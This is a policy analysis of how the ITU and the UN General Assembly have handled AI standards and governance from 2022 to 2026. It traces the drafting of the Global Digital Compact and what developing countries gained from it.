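The ITU's central decision on AI began as a Western initiative. According to the consultant Anthony Rutkowski in CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, the United States and Canada made one proposal in 2022, European governments made another, and the Bucharest conference merged them. The title of ITU's *Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2022) links AI to telecommunications and "information and communication technologies". That phrase could cover much of modern AI, but it does not give the ITU authority over AI standards generally.

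The ITU had more than 470 AI standards and related publications finished or in development by March 2026, according to its *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026). The total includes drafts and background papers, so it can't be compared with SC 42's output. Many of the documents are about using AI to run networks, but others cover security and identity checks for AI agents, as well as robots and other AI systems with bodies. These newer subjects are closer to SC 42's work.

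The ITU's standardization assembly adopted its own AI resolution, Resolution 101, in New Delhi in 2024. The resolution recognises the UN's inter-agency working group on AI, which coordinates more than 60 UN bodies. Leading this group with UNESCO gives the ITU a coordinating role within the UN, separate from its standards work.

Some Asian governments wanted the ITU to go further. APT's *New Res (AI)*, a page from the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity's preparations for Baku, lists a proposed resolution on ITU standards to ensure AI safety and trustworthiness in telecommunications and ICTs. China led the proposal, with help from India, Malaysia and Iran. The proposal comes much closer than the G77's statements to a request for a UN agency to write AI safety standards, although it too is limited to the ITU's field.

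In November 2025, ITU members meeting in Baku adopted Resolution 91, on AI and development. Egypt proposed it and guided it through 12 formal sessions, answering concerns from regional groups and individual countries, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development*. The resolution instructs the ITU's development sector to provide technical assistance and training, especially to developing countries. MEA Tech Watch calls it binding, but the duties it describes fall on the ITU, not on governments or companies. Egypt will also chair the study group on digital transformation until 2029, and AI is one of the group's main themes.

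Governments were still revising that resolution two days before the conference ended. The ITU posted the draft in six languages, more than ISO offers, but restricted it to registered users, as the entry for ITU's *New resolution on AI Technologies in Telecommunication Development* (2025) shows. This meant that a start-up in Cairo without an ITU account could not have read the draft its government was negotiating.

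Training has followed on a small scale. A Japanese-funded project on AI technology and standards trained 253 people from 16 Asia-Pacific countries in 2025. The ITU secretariat has asked for more money for AI, so its budget has not kept up with its new tasks.

### The dispute in Doha

The main challenge to the ITU's AI work came from the United States, at the conference in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. The United States posted its *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026) on 25 October. They would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in Resolution 214, removed references to shared concerns, and barred the ITU from work supporting AI governance, regulation and ethics.

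African states, Arab states, European states and Australia made separate proposals to change the resolution, and China, India and Viet Nam made a joint one. Rutkowski, who wanted to keep the existing resolution, considered all the proposals modest. The US position was therefore unusual even among rich countries.

The US government was not trying to leave the ITU. Convergencia Latina's *United States to fight ITU move to become internet regulator* (2026) reports that in February Arielle Roth, a senior Commerce Department official, backed Bogdan-Martin but promised to fight any ITU move to regulate the internet. The United States also opposed any change to the ITU's constitution, arguing that governments could adjust its direction more easily through resolutions, as rewriting Resolution 214 would have done.

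The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, opposed a wider ITU mandate for a different reason. Its *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) argues that internet governance works because engineers, companies, academics and civil society contribute alongside governments, each according to their expertise. The Society feared that giving the ITU authority over internet standards and network design would fragment the internet and disrupt arrangements that already work well.

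Its objection concerns the internet and applies to AI only by analogy, since an ITU standard for testing chatbots would not split the network. The worry about governments taking over technical decisions does apply to AI, particularly where an ITU text would duplicate work at SC 42. On the other side, the IETF is open to everyone, yet its figures show that most of its participants come from two rich continents.

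Governments agreed on fairly general aims for AI, which were to promote its secure and interoperable use, support the development of international AI standards for more efficient and resilient ICTs, and help developing countries build skills (Gibson, 2026, *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*). The agreement appears to protect the ITU's standards work and training. "Support" could mean writing standards, helping other bodies write them, or both.

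Gibson's account does not mention AI governance, regulation or ethics, the subjects that the United States wanted to put off limits. Governments may have rejected the proposed ban, accepted part of it or avoided the question. According to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*, 158 of the 179 states present signed the provisional Final Acts, which contain the answer but are open only to authorised ITU users.

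## What did the 2024 UN resolutions and the Global Digital Compact give developing countries on standards?

Developing countries gained very little on technical standards from the UN's main AI agreements of 2024. Governments promised them help with skills and infrastructure, and agreed to create a scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. But governments left AI standards to the existing standards bodies and did not ask those bodies to bring in more people from poorer countries. Early drafts of the Global Digital Compact gave the UN a larger role and included a $100 million AI fund, but did not have the UN write AI standards.

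### Two resolutions adopted without a vote

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, 78/265, on 21 March 2024. The United States proposed it and 123 countries co-sponsored it, according to PBS News' *The UN adopts a resolution backing efforts to ensure artificial intelligence is...* (2024). China joined them at the last minute, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported.

China then led a resolution of its own, 78/311, which the Assembly adopted on 1 July. The draft, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2024), had 28 sponsors, 14 of them African and none Western. Fortune (2024) put the final number of sponsors at more than 140. Since the UN has 193 member countries, at least 70 must have sponsored both resolutions.

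| | 78/265 (March 2024) | 78/311 (July 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States | China |
| Technical standards | Encourages compatible standards, for example for labelling AI-generated content | No clause |
| UN role | Helping countries reach consensus on safe AI | "Important role" in AI capacity-building; "central and coordinating role" in development cooperation |
| Developing countries | Help with closing digital divides and joining discussions of AI governance | Training, finance, technology transfer and a part in AI governance forums |
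| Legal weight | Non-binding | Non-binding |

The American resolution was the only one of the two to deal with technical standards. The Assembly used it to encourage countries to develop "internationally interoperable" tools, standards and practices, including ways for people to recognise AI-generated content. It did not decide who should write these standards, so a labelling standard from SC 42 would fit the clause as well as one from the ITU or an industry consortium.

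China and its co-sponsors wrote about capacity-building instead. They asked developed countries for training, technical assistance and joint research centres, but the centres would be voluntary and any technology transfer would be "on mutually agreed terms". They also asked the UN Secretary-General to report, "within existing resources", on the problems developing countries face in building AI capacity.

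In resolution 78/311, the phrase "central and coordinating role" refers to the UN's work on international development cooperation, which covers far more than AI and does not include governing it. On AI governance, the sponsors wanted developing countries to have effective and equitable representation in international "processes and forums", which could be read generously to include SC 42. However, that wording is in the preamble, which does not instruct anyone to act, and the nearest operative clause asks only the UN system to promote meaningful participation.

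Civil society groups wanted more from the American resolution too. In the *Joint Civil Society Statement UN General Assembly Resolution on AI*, published by Derechos Digitales, they complained that the resolution's paragraphs on the digital divide called for "stronger partnerships" when funding commitments were urgently needed.

Both resolutions passed without a vote, partly because their sponsors had resolved most objections beforehand. The United States spent months negotiating its text with more than 120 countries, including Russia, China and Cuba, according to News On AIR's *UN General Assembly approves first resolution on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). China held four rounds of consultations, according to the state news agency Xinhua in China Daily's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024). The texts were also easy to accept because they were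 non-binding and committed no new money.

The United States and China also had political reasons not to block each other. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called the resolutions complementary and thanked the United States for its positive role, Fortune reported. BNN Bloomberg described the same events as a contest to write the rules for AI. Both accounts can be true, because each country could claim leadership on AI at the UN as long as the other didn't block its resolution. Adoption without a vote means that no country insisted on voting. PBS News inferred from it that all 193 members were in support, which is a stronger claim.

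### What governments asked for in the Compact talks

The Swedish and Zambian ambassadors were already overseeing negotiations on the Global Digital Compact when the Group of 77 asked on 12 February 2024 for the UN to have a "leading role" in governing AI. It also proposed an international technology framework that would give developing countries preferential access to advanced technologies.

By the end of that month, the Group of 77 was worried about the American resolution. The outline of the Compact had only a placeholder for the chapter on AI because of other discussions at the UN, including those on the resolution. The group objected that these discussions, which it called preliminary attempts, should not pre-empt the Compact, and it repeated its demand for a leading UN role.

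When the Compact's first full draft appeared in April, the G77 considered its AI proposals a good basis but was much less happy with its language on technology transfer. The draft described such transfers as "voluntary" and "on mutually agreed terms", and the group called this excessive caveating unacceptable. The next revision dropped "voluntary" from that sentence, but the final Compact kept "mutually agreed terms". By July, China and 27 other countries had put the same phrase in their own resolution.

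The Group of 77 also wanted new UN bodies only where they filled a gap or strengthened existing arrangements, and pointed to the UN's shortage of cash. This caution would apply to a new UN agency for AI standards, although the group did not mention one. Nor did it mention technical standards for AI in its four statements between February and May 2024. In the last of these, on the first revision, it mostly praised the draft for being shorter and reserved judgement on the substance.

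Records of what other governments said are less reliable. The website Digital Watch publishes machine-generated notes and warns that they may contain mistakes. *First round of informal consultations with member states, observers and stakeholders* (2024) wrongly lists Uganda as the representative of the G7. However, the notes for Bangladesh match the text that the Permanent Mission of Bangladesh to the UN (2024) published on the digital divide and capacity-building.

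According to the February notes, Botswana, speaking for the African Group (the African countries' caucus at the UN), asked for money, technology transfer and technical assistance. It wanted digital policy to be part of a wider reform of the global financial system, and feared that AI would deepen inequalities. Brazil supported an international scientific body on digital technology, including AI. China considered the UN the most suitable place to discuss AI rules. None of these summaries contains a request for a UN body to write AI standards.

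Some richer countries put more emphasis on people outside government. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, recognised the UN's role but wanted companies, engineers, academics and civil society to share in digital governance, according to the notes in Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* (2024). That position fits ISO and IEC, where many experts come from companies, better than it fits a committee of governments. Colombia, a G77 member, also defended the multi-stakeholder model for the internet, so the split was not simply between rich and poor countries.

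### How the UN's "central role" became an "important" one

In the zero draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, dated 1 April 2024, governments would have recognised the UN's "central role" in supporting international AI governance. Successive revisions changed "central" to "vital" in May, "critical" in June and "important" in July.

| Draft | UN role in AI governance | Dialogue | Request to standards bodies | AI fund |
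|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 1 April | "central", in supporting it | Annual, with experts from inside and outside government; promotes AI safety standards | Collaborate on harmonising standards | $100 million |
| Revision 1, 15 May | "vital", in supporting and facilitating it | Annual contact group of government experts; no task on standards | Collaborate, building on the ITU's work | $100 million |
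| Revision 2, 26 June | "critical", in enabling and supporting it | Annual, for member states | Collaborate through the World Standards Cooperation, among other channels | Yes, with no sum |
| Revision 3, 11 July | "important", in shaping, enabling and supporting it | No set frequency; governments and others | Collaborate; no channel named | Financing options only |
| Adopted text, 22 September | As in revision 3 | As in revision 3 | As in revision 3 | Voluntary financing options only |

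"Important" is weaker than "central", because many organisations can be important at once. But the verbs became stronger. In the April version the UN would only have supported AI governance, while from July it was also to help shape it. Diplomats who want a larger UN role can therefore find some support in the final wording, though no version gave the UN the job of writing technical standards.

In May, the first revision of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) removed the dialogue's task of promoting AI safety standards. This was probably a smaller loss for developing countries than it looks, because the UN would have been promoting standards that most of its members had no part in developing. Under the zero draft, the standards would have come from "national AI Safety Summits and related international processes", and only 28 countries and the EU had signed the declaration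 at the first such summit, in Britain in 2023.

The change to the scientific panel may matter more. In April and May, drafters wanted the panel to help develop common definitions of AI, taxonomies and methods of assessment. They had dropped this task by 26 June, when the second revision of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) appeared. The task was close to the work of SC 42, which has published a standard on AI terminology. A panel with members from every region could have given developing countries another way to influence how engineers define and test AI.

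The request to standards bodies was in the Compact from the beginning, so it did not replace the dialogue's task. The main change was in how much prominence it gave the UN. From 15 May to 26 June, the draft asked standards bodies to build "on work by ITU". The June draft instead mentioned the World Standards Cooperation, in which the ITU is an equal partner of ISO and IEC. That reference disappeared too in July.

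In the adopted *Global Digital Compact*, governments ask standards bodies to collaborate on interoperable AI standards that uphold "safety, reliability, sustainability and human rights". They do not ask these bodies to change their membership, lower their fees or pay for experts to attend. In a separate paragraph of the same chapter, governments call for "full and equal representation of all countries, especially developing countries" in AI governance. This wording is stronger than anything in the April draft and close to what the G77 had asked for, but nobody has to apply it to SC 42.

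The data chapter in the April 2024 draft of the Global Digital Compact came closest to giving the UN a role in standards. Under that draft, two UN commissions, one on statistics and one on science and technology, would have convened talks where governments and others would agree on data standards and definitions, including standards to prevent bias, which matter a great deal for AI. The final Compact still commits governments to developing such standards by 2030, but without specifying where. The commission on science and technology instead received a working group on the broader subject of data governance.

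### The objections of July 2024

The ambassadors tried to finish the Compact in July with a silence procedure, under which a draft passes unless a government objects before a deadline. They circulated the third revision, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), without publishing it, but it leaked. The G77, the EU, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand were among those that objected, according to Surasky's *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (2024). A group of civil society organisations also understood that governments had objected (Derechos Digitales, *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact*, 2024).

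Surasky reports that governments reopened the paragraphs on AI governance. By this account, the United States and China disagreed over AI, the EU was more willing than either to restrict it, developing countries wanted to treat it as a global good, and G77 members also disagreed among themselves. The account is a personal blog post, and Surasky mixes up the sponsors of the two Assembly resolutions, so it is better evidence of a broad dispute than of the dispute's details. Surasky does not link any government to the change from "central" to "important".

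The objections, whatever they were, did not restore the earlier wording. The sentence on the UN's role and the request to standards bodies are the same in the July draft and the final Compact, apart from an extra reference to one of the UN's development goals.

On the day the Compact was adopted, the Group of 77 welcomed it and said governments had agreed to an "Annual" dialogue on AI "under the auspices of the UN". Both phrases come from the June draft, which the group seems to have had in mind. The final Compact places the dialogue "within the United Nations", on the margins of existing meetings, and sets no frequency for it.

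### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

Governments left the details of the panel and the Dialogue to later talks, which Costa Rica and Spain led from January 2025. The Group of 77 wanted the panel to help governments take advantage of AI as well as understand it. In June 2025 the group refused to support the draft resolution, and the talks continued into the summer.

The General Assembly set the terms for the panel and the Dialogue on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, but neither body can write or approve technical standards. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and publish an annual report that should be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The resolution scheduled the Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027, roughly restoring the annual schedule that had been dropped from the Compact.

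They could still affect standards indirectly. If the panel found that common safety tests work badly in African languages, for example, a national standards body could use the panel's report to argue for changes in SC 42. The standards body would need someone in the committee to make that argument, and the resolution does not provide for this.

### The standards database

The UN has done more to coordinate standards bodies. In September 2024 its High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts appointed by the Secretary-General, proposed an "AI standards exchange". Standards bodies, companies and civil society would use it to keep a register of AI standards and identify gaps. The ITU, ISO, IEC and other organisations have since set up an AI Standards Exchange Database, which provides the register but not necessarily the rest of the proposal.

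A searchable database is useful to a small ministry that cannot follow several standards bodies. An official in Lusaka drafting procurement rules for AI can use it to find out which standards already exist. But ISO and IEC still sell many of the documents, and being able to look up a standard does not give a country a say in writing it.

### The missing fund

The $100 million in the April and May drafts was a target for voluntary contributions from governments, companies and charities. Divided equally among the 134 members of the G77, it would have come to about $750,000 each. The money was to pay for data sets, computing power, training and AI projects for development. The drafts did not mention sending experts to standards committees, so even full funding might have done little to increase developing countries' participation in SC 42.

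The fund's target sum was dropped in June, and in July the fund itself was replaced by a request for "innovative financing options". The final text was slightly better for developing countries than the July draft, because under it the Secretary-General had to take into account the advisory body's proposal for a Global Fund on AI. The final text also added the word "voluntary".

At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a fund of $3 billion, 30 times the original target.

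### The United States turns against UN governance of AI

The United States led the Assembly's first AI resolution under President Biden, but its position changed under President Trump. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The same week, China endorsed the UN as the main channel for governing AI at the launch of the Global Dialogue.

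Few governments have followed the American lead. When the Assembly voted on the scientific panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries, including many American allies, voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The vote shows broad support for a UN role in providing evidence on AI, which is much less contentious than a role in regulating AI or writing standards.

The American objection does not extend to international standards in general. ANSI still runs the secretariat of SC 42, and the United States has an interest in keeping technical work there. Its proposal to keep the ITU out of AI governance was consistent with that interest. American opposition makes it harder for developing countries to move standards work to the UN, but it gives the United States no reason to oppose more African or Asian experts in SC 42.
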